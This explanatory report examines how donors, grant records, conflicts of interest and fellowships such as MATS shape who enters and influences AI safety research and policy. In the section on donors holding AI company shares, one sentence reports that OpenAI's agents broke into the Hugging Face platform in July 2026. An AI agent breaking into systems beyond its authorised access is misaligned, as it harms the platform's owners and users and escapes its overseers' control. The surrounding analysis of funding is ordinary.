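# How funding networks and shared affiliations shape who enters and influences AI research and policy

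## What funding networks are and how they could shape AI research and policy

Donors, companies and public agencies pay for the laboratories, think tanks, fellowships and staff posts where people research artificial intelligence and advise governments about it. A *funding network* is a set of donors and the people and organisations they pay, linked by recorded grants, salaries or donations. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, a few donors supply much of the philanthropic money, and two people who argue for the same law may well owe their jobs to the same foundation. The foundation's money may have brought them into the field or gone to them when they were already entering it, or the two may be acting together.

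The question became politically charged in September 2026, when Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism, a movement that has helped fund AI safety, by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described organisations with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation.

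An invented example shows why the influence of funding networks is hard to judge. Ana and Ben are legislative aides who attended the same AI policy fellowship and now support the same AI bill. They have a *shared affiliation*, a tie through the same employer, programme, university group, movement or board. If both wanted strict rules for AI before they applied, their agreement is a *selection effect*, a difference between participants and other people that existed before the programme and would have appeared without it. The *counterfactual effect* of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Ana would be practising tax law without the fellowship, while Ben already had an offer from a committee, the effect is large for Ana's career and close to zero for Ben's, though their CVs look the same.

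Ana and Ben may also be friends. If they became friends because they already agreed about AI, the friendship does not explain their agreement. This tendency of similar people to form ties is called *homophily*. *Coordination* requires more than any of these connections, because separate parties must act on an agreement, an instruction or a shared plan. Ana and Ben would be coordinating if the fellowship's donor asked them both to back the bill and they did so for that reason, or if they divided up the offices to lobby.

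How suspicious the overlap should look depends on the size of the field. Suppose 40 aides work on AI, 10 of them went through the fellowship, and 20 support the bill. Even if the fellowship had no bearing on who supports the bill, the 190 possible pairs of supporters would include about 11 pairs of former fellows. A chart linking six such pairs would show fewer than expected by chance. This kind of calculation is called a *null model*. It estimates how much overlap would appear by chance, given the size of the field and how active each member is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. They therefore tend to pass through the same few places, which should produce a lot of innocent overlap.

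### Who pays

The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). AI is one of more than a dozen causes it funds. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it also pays for malaria vaccine trials, housing advocacy and campaigns for farm animals, and it compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much philanthropy could achieve in them.

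Several smaller funders have ties of varying closeness to effective altruism. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists funders including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. These funding sources partly overlap. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund also listed, gets its initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so two researchers who name different funders may depend on the same fortune.

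AI companies influence the field mostly as employers. They and their investors also pay for lobbyists and political committees. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has started making grants. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds both academic work on AI safety and research meant to make AI more capable.

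Another group of foundations is concerned instead with jobs, civil rights, democracy and the power of AI companies. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition of ten of them, including Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* lists as democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. Much of the research called "AI ethics", which studies harms caused by existing systems, is more closely aligned with these funders than with Coefficient Giving.

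Governments also provide funding through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US National Science Foundation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a single-author history based on 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is doubtful, because the grants it itemises from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

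### How effective altruism turned to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Concern about AI started separately. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and for years a handful of people there and elsewhere worked on the subject with hardly any money. Longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, connected EA with concern about AI.

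Large donors arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk and, on a smaller scale, Open Philanthropy funded research grants for academics through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The following year Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years. He wrote that only a few organisations worked on the risks, that most of them had ties to EA, and that they had few experienced AI researchers on staff. He thought philanthropy could help increase the number of people working on the problem. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant.

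Coefficient Giving now says that it "jumpstarted" the field. But by Karnofsky's account, the EA-linked groups were there before his grants, and he went looking for them. He also openly set out to enlarge the field. Funders use the terms *capacity-building* and field-building for spending on courses, fellowships, events and student groups meant to increase the number or skill of the people in a field. Karnofsky presents the turn to AI as a risky bet, but critics see a different motive. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the EA movement a Trojan horse that its leaders and funders use to bring transhumanism, the project of remaking humans through technology, into respectable charity.

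Both accounts describe deliberate spending, but neither establishes its effects. Open Philanthropy reviewed its share of the 2015 grants when the projects were a year and a half old. It wrote that success was "somewhat difficult to assess" because the aim had been to grow a field. It could count the projects, but it could not compare the field with how it would have developed without the grants.

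### What sociology calls such groups

Two terms from social science fit groups like these, one better than the other. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Unlike members of an interest group, they would leave the debate if those causal beliefs turned out to be wrong.

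*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) applies the term "epistemic community" to AI safety, but defines it more loosely than Haas did, requiring only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. AI safety fits Haas's definition poorly because he reserved the term for groups whose knowledge base has consensus support, and experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If a group shared principles but the facts remained in dispute, he classed it with interest groups and social movements.

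*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) defines a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised, collective effort to change how a field thinks, against what most of its members accept. This seems a closer fit. According to the theory, such movements do better when they have access to research funding, jobs, and places where members can spend time with potential recruits. If that is right, new fields grow through patrons and recruitment whether or not their ideas are sound, and some open coordination is part of what defines a movement. A donor who funds a fellowship is then no more sinister than one who funds a chair in genetics.

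People who build the AI safety field have read this theory. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, interviewed Frickel about it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, and later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Frickel told him that, in practice, the theory was something like a recipe still under development, and that case studies could not show how far it generalises. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, makes a similar complaint about the work that followed Haas, most of which looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) points out that the theory lists the conditions that favour a movement but explains little about the mechanisms, that is, how a particular source of money changes what particular people do.

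### Four routes from money to influence

Funding could plausibly shape AI research and policy in four ways. It can bring in people who would never have entered the field otherwise, help those who would have come anyway to enter sooner or stay, determine which views get paid positions, and direct what funded people say. These mechanisms can all operate at once, but they leave different evidence.

Most people who say that a donor built a field mean **recruitment**. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and chooses a career in AI risk. But the student was already interested in the ethics of the technology and went looking for like-minded people, so it is unclear how much the group influenced that choice. A programme's list of *placements*, the jobs or temporary posts that people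 take up through it or after it, has the same weakness, because those people might have entered the field anyway. Better evidence would come from a *near-miss comparison* between people whom a programme narrowly accepted and people whom it narrowly rejected. If the programme recruits, the accepted group should enter the field more often, and the gap should last. The gap should be widest among people with good careers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving recently made a grant aimed at such people, for an institute led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

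With **acceleration and retention**, the same people end up in the field, but they arrive sooner or stay longer. If a fellowship only speeds up entry, the gap in a near-miss comparison should close over time. Suppose that a year after a fellowship, 60% of the accepted applicants and 40% of the rejected ones work on AI safety, and that four years later the figure is 60% for both. The fellowship brought people in sooner, which may matter a great deal if the technology is moving fast, but it added nobody. Someone who looked only at the first-year results would have concluded that it recruited a third of the fellows working in the field. Retention shows up in departures. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and if pay is what keeps people in the field, more of them should leave when a grant ends. The collapse of the cryptocurrency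 exchange FTX in November 2022 abruptly ended a large source of grants, yet Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. This is weak evidence about retention, though, because other donors kept funding the community.

A funder can also change a field through its **choice of views**, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose specialists are evenly split over whether governments should license large AI models, and a donor pays salaries only to those in favour. A few years later, the full-time experts would look like a consensus, even though all of them are sincere. Evidence of this effect would be a difference in opinion between funded people and equally qualified people without funding.

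That difference is hard to measure, partly because many of the people who are passed over never applied, so there is no record of a rejection. Coefficient Giving, for example, usually finds its grantees through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, says the organisation designed its process to give major weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers, so the opinions of a few staff members can matter a lot. It also helps create organisations it thinks should exist. None of this is unique to EA, since the Humanity AI foundations choose by topic and companies hire for their own research agendas.

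Some evidence points the other way. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that the amount of published research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was about 37 times what the field's roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. This is probably because grant records leave out salaries at companies such as Anthropic, which employs many interpretability researchers, though it might instead mean that ideas spread without funders.

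**Direction** is the route that accusations of coordination usually imply, and it requires the most specific proof, such as conditions in a grant agreement, drafts with a donor's edits, circulated talking points, or positions that change soon after the money arrives. Similar wording in two reports is weak evidence because people who read the same papers write alike. Open Philanthropy has said that it has no "institutional view" on AI. A donor's statement about itself is not strong evidence, but outsiders can check this one. Open disagreement among its grantees would support it, and even one leaked instruction would weaken it. Employers normally have the power to direct their staff, so no leak is needed to show that a company can require its policy staff to defend its position on a bill.

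Funding can change what readers see without any instruction or coordination, as when a grantee drops a criticism because the donor might dislike it. Grant agreements and emails would not show this, but confidential interviews might, if grantees were willing to admit it.

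## What grant records show about who pays for AI research and advocacy

Grant records are the easiest evidence to obtain about a funding network. Funders publish databases, US nonprofits file tax returns that anyone can inspect, grantees announce the money they receive, and companies describe their giving in press releases and financial accounts. Each source leaves out different funding, so a total taken from only one can be badly wrong.

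### How to read the records

A funder's own database is the natural place to start. In the one that Coefficient Giving kept under its old name, Open Philanthropy, each entry gives a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Even such simple entries can be easy to misread. Open Philanthropy listed two grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, under the same title in November 2024, one for $400,000 and the other for $600,000. They are probably separate grants, but someone tidying the data could easily delete one as a duplicate. A single figure can also cover several grants. Open Philanthropy reported four grants to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, as one sum of $9.42 million.

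According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases cover the "vast majority" of its grants, and entries usually appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first. In rare cases they withhold a grant because publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. A politically sensitive grant for advocacy is therefore more likely to be missing than a grant for mathematics. Until mid-2025 the organisation also published a short summary of most grantees' work. Its largest AI grants came after it stopped doing so, and they tend to have the least detailed public descriptions as a result.

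Other foundations record grants differently. The Hewlett Foundation, a large US foundation that works on many causes, lists a grant in its *Grants* database only after the board has approved it. But the entries include the grant's length, so readers can calculate the average amount per year.

Donors have less control over what their tax returns show. Nearly every tax-exempt organisation in the United States with more than $50,000 in annual revenue must file some version of Form 990, and private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists their grants. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* collects the returns of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In the year to June 2024, the latest it covers, the foundation paid out $377 million for charitable purposes and held $7.94 billion in assets, enough for about 21 years of giving at that rate. The $377 million covers every cause the couple support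 and predates most of the recent growth in their AI giving.

Two researchers could also assign the same grants to different years. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 uses the 2022 version of the form, but ProPublica lists the same return under 2023.

One funder may also file several tax returns. Siviq, an index of tax filings, lists Tuna as an officer or board member of five organisations that filed for 2024, including Good Ventures Foundation, Open Philanthropy Action Fund and Coefficient Giving Advisors. Searching for only one organisation misses the others, but adding up all five risks counting transfers between them twice. The legal payer may not have chosen the grantee, either. Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, notes that Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving.

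Grant records often don't name the original donor when money passes through a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction at once and later advises the charity on where to send the money. The charity then reports the grant as its own. *Regranting*, in which one grantmaker gives money to another to distribute, also hides the original donor. Kindora, a grants database, lists a 2025 grant of $562,000 to Longview Philanthropy from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Longview also recommends and makes grants, so it may have passed the money on. The grant's stated purpose, to "fund charitable activities", is too general to show what the money was for.

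Some support never takes the form of a grant. An AI company's employee may give away shares, and a cloud provider may let a laboratory use its computers for free. Salaries are probably the largest omission from grant records. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it does its safety and interpretability research inside the business because the work also has commercial value. The cost appears among ordinary expenses, where an outsider can't easily separate it from product development. Company accounts sometimes reveal giving that grant databases miss. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

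### Checking the large grants of 2026

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it expects its 2026 total to pass $1 billion. It describes these totals as covering technical safety, security and field-building but doesn't mention policy, so they may leave out some of the grants that matter most for advocacy.

Grant records also count promises, which differ from payments. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. But its commitments to AI, biosecurity (more than $150 million) and charities that GiveWell recommends ($1 billion) already total more than $2 billion, before counting farm animals or housing. The most likely explanation is that it commits money in one year and pays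 some of it in later ones.

Coverage of 2026 repeatedly mentioned Redwood's $36 million grant, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described the laboratory as running on it. But Smith, writing in September 2026, dated the grant to "last November", which makes it a 2025 grant. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended a larger sum for Redwood, more than $70 million over two years. It is unclear from the announcement whether this is in addition to the $36 million.

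The length of a grant matters as much as its date. Open Philanthropy earlier granted Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. The new money comes to at least $35 million a year, about five times the earlier rate.

The other grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that works on mathematical and experimental methods for making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient Giving says this is its largest AI safety grant ever. According to Resolution, $108 million of it is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs, so only the base grant is certain.

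Much of the money goes to training and recruitment. According to a post on Multiplier by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff made up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. That is about $14 million per person, so a few people's judgement has a large effect on which programmes exist. The approval process concentrates this influence further, since a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

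### How other funders compare

Figures for other funders are reported in different ways. The Humanity AI coalition, which includes Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, announced a joint total. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which awards research grants and has companies and private foundations among its partners. Anthropic has pledged both cash and shares.

| Funder | Latest figure | What it counts |
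|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments, some lasting several years |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building team | Over $150 million in 2025 | Mostly AI; probably overlaps with the row above |
| Humanity AI (ten foundations) | $500 million | A joint pledge for work on AI and society |
| Alignment Project | £27 million since July 2025 | Public, company and foundation money together |
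| Anthropic, effects of AI on work | $200 million | A pledge to study and address job losses |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | Any charitable purpose |

The amount in the last row is far larger than the others. Five percent of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. But little of this money may reach AI research, since the possible uses Anthropic mentions include large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

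The fund's grants will be harder to track than a foundation's because Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company that it owns outright, and such a company doesn't file a Form 990-PF listing its grants. Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving, but the promise doesn't cover Anthropic's other money.

Part of Anthropic's $200 million will pay for research into harm that its own products may cause, and the company has a commercial reason to prefer reassuring answers. Fortune (2026) reported one critic's more general view that governments should also study AI's benefits and harms, so that this work isn't left to AI companies. A foundation that pays for research into a danger it already believes in raises a similar concern, although it has less to lose commercially from an inconvenient answer.

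Public money is hard to separate from private money. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences as well as British and Canadian public bodies. Its £27 million is therefore an upper limit on the public contribution, and adding it to the companies' own totals would count some money twice. Pooled foundation money is also hard to measure. Bridgespan's *Philanthropic Collaborations Database* (2026) covers more than 300 collaborative funds, but the funds report their own data and can leave any question blank.

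### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is a funder's share of an organisation's income over a given period. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, so its share is 100%. Resolution says it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and runs events for the field, is a better test because it names several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the organisation's commitments for 2025 and lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists a single grant to FAR.AI of $28,675,000 in September 2025. If FAR.AI's total includes that grant, Coefficient Giving supplied as much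 as 96% of it. "Over $30 million" is imprecise, but the share would still be 82% if the total were $35 million.

This is a share of new commitments, which may differ from FAR.AI's annual budget because the large grant may cover several years and the organisation may have other income. Its tax returns would eventually show whether the two differ. For now, the two records support only the conclusion that all the other funders together probably supplied less than a fifth of what FAR.AI raised that year.

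Regranting can make an organisation look less dependent than it is. Suppose a laboratory gets $6 million from a large foundation, $2 million from a regranter and $2 million from an unrelated donor. The foundation's direct share is 60%. If the regranter gets half its own money from the same foundation, another $1 million came from there indirectly, and the effective share is 70%. In general:

*effective share = (direct grants + each regranter's grant × the funder's share of that regranter's money) ÷ total income*

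The calculation is useful here because Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for regranting. A group already funded by Coefficient Giving could receive some of that budget and truthfully list Resolution as a second funder, though the money for both grants would come from Coefficient Giving. Anyone adding up grants across the field would also count the regranted money twice, once when Resolution received it and again when Resolution gave it out.

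A funder's share of a field depends mostly on what the field is taken to include. Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 would be about 72% of the total if the field consisted only of Coefficient Giving, Humanity AI and the Alignment Project. This estimate spreads Humanity AI's $500 million evenly over five years and counts the Alignment Project's whole £27 million (about $36 million) as one year's money. Including a hypothetical $1 billion for safety researchers' salaries at AI companies would lower the share to 24%. An article about philanthropy could fairly use the first figure and an article about research the second, so a claim that one donor dominates "AI safety" doesn't mean much unless the writer says which is meant.

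A high share also doesn't prove that a funder has much leverage. An organisation that gets 40% of its budget from one donor can risk annoying that donor if three others would gladly step in, but probably can't if it has nowhere else to go. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If he is right, the field depends very heavily on philanthropy as a whole. Its dependence on Coefficient Giving in particular is a separate matter, and new donors could reduce that quickly.

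### When donors own shares in AI companies

Many of those new donors will owe their money to AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and KQED reported that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Smith cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger calculates that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation does. That figure covers all causes and assumes both listings go ahead as planned.

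Some older donors also have a stake in AI companies. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about Moskovitz, who was one of Anthropic's first investors and a non-voting observer on its board. The newspaper expected his investment to be worth billions. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, therefore had a large financial interest in one of the companies that its grantees study.

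A donor's conflict of interest can shape the AI debate even if no one behaves badly. A donor with Anthropic shares stands to lose money if a new law stops the company from training larger models, and the same donor helps decide which of the company's critics get salaries. The donor could shape the debate just by renewing grants to groups that want moderate rules more often than grants to groups that want a halt. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA's ties to AI companies have become too close and that the movement is too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

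Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny, an argument that would hold even if every donor were perfectly impartial. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the incident. One was Redwood, which relies on funding from Coefficient Giving. A fall in AI shares could shrink the budgets of such groups just when they had the most to investigate.

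Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed. One commenter suggested that safety funding might matter much less if that happened. This is persuasive if shares fall because AI has stalled, but less so if the technology keeps improving and shares fall because of a price war or because a government has shut down one company in favour of another.

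Moskovitz and Tuna have replied that they invested in Anthropic to promote safety, and Moskovitz has publicly worried that the company is moving too fast for society to control. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected the label and said his organisation doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That answer is incomplete because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic.

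A more substantial reply came in October 2026. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will give any future shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The stated purpose is to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. The policy helps, but it covers only future shares, so it doesn't settle what happens to the older Anthropic stake.

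It also leaves a weaker incentive, because Coefficient Giving already spends heavily on malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its commitments to GiveWell's recommended programmes, many of them against malaria, at $4.5 billion over three years. If donated shares pay for nets that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have bought, a rise in the share price still frees money for the funder's other causes.

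Relying on donations from Anthropic employees is less risky than the comparison with FTX suggests. FTX's collapse left some EA-aligned nonprofits without grants they had relied on. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, and quotes the view that nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned shares if the industry crashed. Future gifts could still shrink or stop.

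It's unclear which way a stake in Anthropic would push a donor. David Sacks complains that EA-linked groups want too much regulation, whereas Williams thinks the movement is too close to the industry to stop it. Both could be right if the funded groups favour rules strict enough to burden Anthropic's rivals but mild enough to leave Anthropic in business. Researchers could test for this by comparing Coefficient Giving's grantees with similar groups whose donors own no AI shares. If the shares matter, the grantees should criticise Anthropic less often than OpenAI for similar conduct, and they should be less likely than the other groups to support a halt to training. Until someone makes that comparison, the shares show little more than that donors have a motive.

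### Paying for journalism

Donors also pay for some of the journalism that would examine these funding networks. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, will spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on coverage of AI by newsrooms and independent journalists. Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism — General Support* (2026) lists a grant of $816,000 from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell in November 2024, and the post on Multiplier lists Tarbell among the capacity-building team's biggest grantees. A newspaper that takes a Tarbell grant may therefore be receiving Coefficient Giving's money indirectly, while its readers see only Tarbell's name.

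A newspaper that takes grants can help protect its editorial independence if only its editors choose and edit stories, the funder sees no drafts, and the paper discloses the grant beside any article it helped pay for, preferably naming the original donor. A written policy isn't enough on its own, because outsiders can check the disclosures but usually can't check who saw a draft.

These rules protect against interference in a particular story but do much less about which subjects get covered. If a donor pays for three reporters to cover catastrophic risk and nobody pays for one to cover working conditions in data centres, the balance of coverage changes even if each reporter is free to write anything. A good test would be whether funded reporters investigate the funder's other grantees as readily as they investigate AI companies. For a newspaper that sells its archive to an AI company, the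 test would be whether its reporters investigate that company as readily as they investigate grant-funded groups.

### What a grant is evidence of

A grant shows that a funder supported an organisation, and it usually means that the two had access to each other, sometimes considerable access. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers encourage grantees to come back with bigger plans. Its new grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years, compared with less than half that over the previous four. Annual support has therefore risen to more than two and a half times its earlier level. A funder that can increase its support this much has a real say in how large an organisation becomes, and so in how many people hear from it.

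The public terms of these grants contain little sign that funders tell grantees what to study or conclude. Resolution's conditional money depends on hiring and computing needs. The organisation also says that evidence of why alignment is hard would be an acceptable result, so its funder has not paid for a particular answer. Redwood's early grants were for general support, which normally leaves the recipient free to choose its own projects. Private terms could be stricter, and a grantee that wants a renewal may follow its funder's preferences without being told to.

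If Coefficient Giving's database listed the fellowship that the two legislative aides, Ana and Ben, attended, the entry would show that Coefficient Giving helped pay for the programme. It might also suggest that the programme's director could get a meeting with a grantmaker, but it would not show that the donor had ever contacted either aide about the bill.

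## Where fellows of AI safety research programmes go

Researchers use surveys of former fellows and LinkedIn career histories to find out what fellows do after a programme ends, because grant records don't show this. The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that has trained AI safety researchers since late 2021 and now runs three cohorts a year, mainly in Berkeley and London.

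### What a fellowship provides

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on research under a mentor, who typically works at an AI company, a safety nonprofit or a government institute. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow housing, meals, travel, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Fellows also get office space and a research manager who helps them plan the project. About three-quarters stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS.

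The people fellows meet on these programmes may matter as much as the money. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Almost two-thirds had met a research collaborator there, and 30% said they would have come without a stipend.

The stipend also affects who applies. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, defends paying fellows less than technology companies pay interns. He argues that a willingness to give up salary helps to identify people who share the programme's values. This deliberate selection is a sensible way to recruit, but it makes the later career figures harder to interpret, because people who take a pay cut to work on AI safety were probably already likely to stay in the field.

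### How mentors choose fellows

MATS first has to choose its mentors, a process Kidd described in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS sponsors the podcast, and the host has donated to MATS. A committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates the candidates, and its ratings largely determine which subjects MATS supports. Governance researchers have tended to get low ratings, and governance made up about 10% of the programme at the time.

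MATS keeps its advisers' names confidential so that they can be frank. Kidd compares this to anonymous peer review and says the integrity of the process depends on MATS's staff and its main funders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the statistics MATS had published did little to help him check the process. His objection matters because the committee influences which views are represented in paid positions.

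*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts of applications, describes how the summer 2026 fellows were chosen. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest against set criteria, and about 600 reached the final stage. They applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Some mentors set their own tests, such as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research project.

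References from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference. People who already have contacts in the field therefore seem to have an advantage, though their referees may also be better at judging who can do the work.

Selection into MATS is imprecise. Applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Luck probably decides many close cases, so MATS would be a good place to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. About 63 applicants for summer 2026 ended up on the waiting list. But mentors rate only the people who got in, so their ratings can't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

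### Moving between programmes

Christopher Clay looked beyond MATS in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, compiling 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. Of these fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, which implies that about 13 did both.

MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS (15.1%) than after it (6.9%). At ERA, a programme in Cambridge, fewer fellows had done another fellowship before (9.5%) than did one after (20.2%). Clay infers that ERA leads people into other programmes, while MATS tends to come later. MATS's rapid growth could explain part of the difference, because its newest fellows have had little time to do another fellowship.

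The two strongest links, with 13 people each, were between MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme, and between ERA and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A rough null model suggests that the link between ERA and GovAI is more than chance. If the 25 ERA fellows who did another fellowship had been spread across the other eight programmes in proportion to programme size, about five would have gone to GovAI. However, both programmes are in England and attract people interested in AI policy, which could explain the link without anyone having steered fellows from one to the other.

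The counts are less precise than their decimal places imply, because Clay seems to have listed some people under only one of the programmes they attended. Nine people are linked to both GovAI and IAPS, a policy research institute, yet his table shows only four IAPS alumni who did any other fellowship. ERA's count of 25 may therefore be too low, but even with another dozen people, the expected number going to GovAI would be under eight.

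Clay was surprised that so few people had done an earlier fellowship, and takes this as a sign that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual path. His data probably understate earlier participation because, as he points out, people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. Someone who reached MATS through a university EA group would also count as an outsider.

### Who employs them

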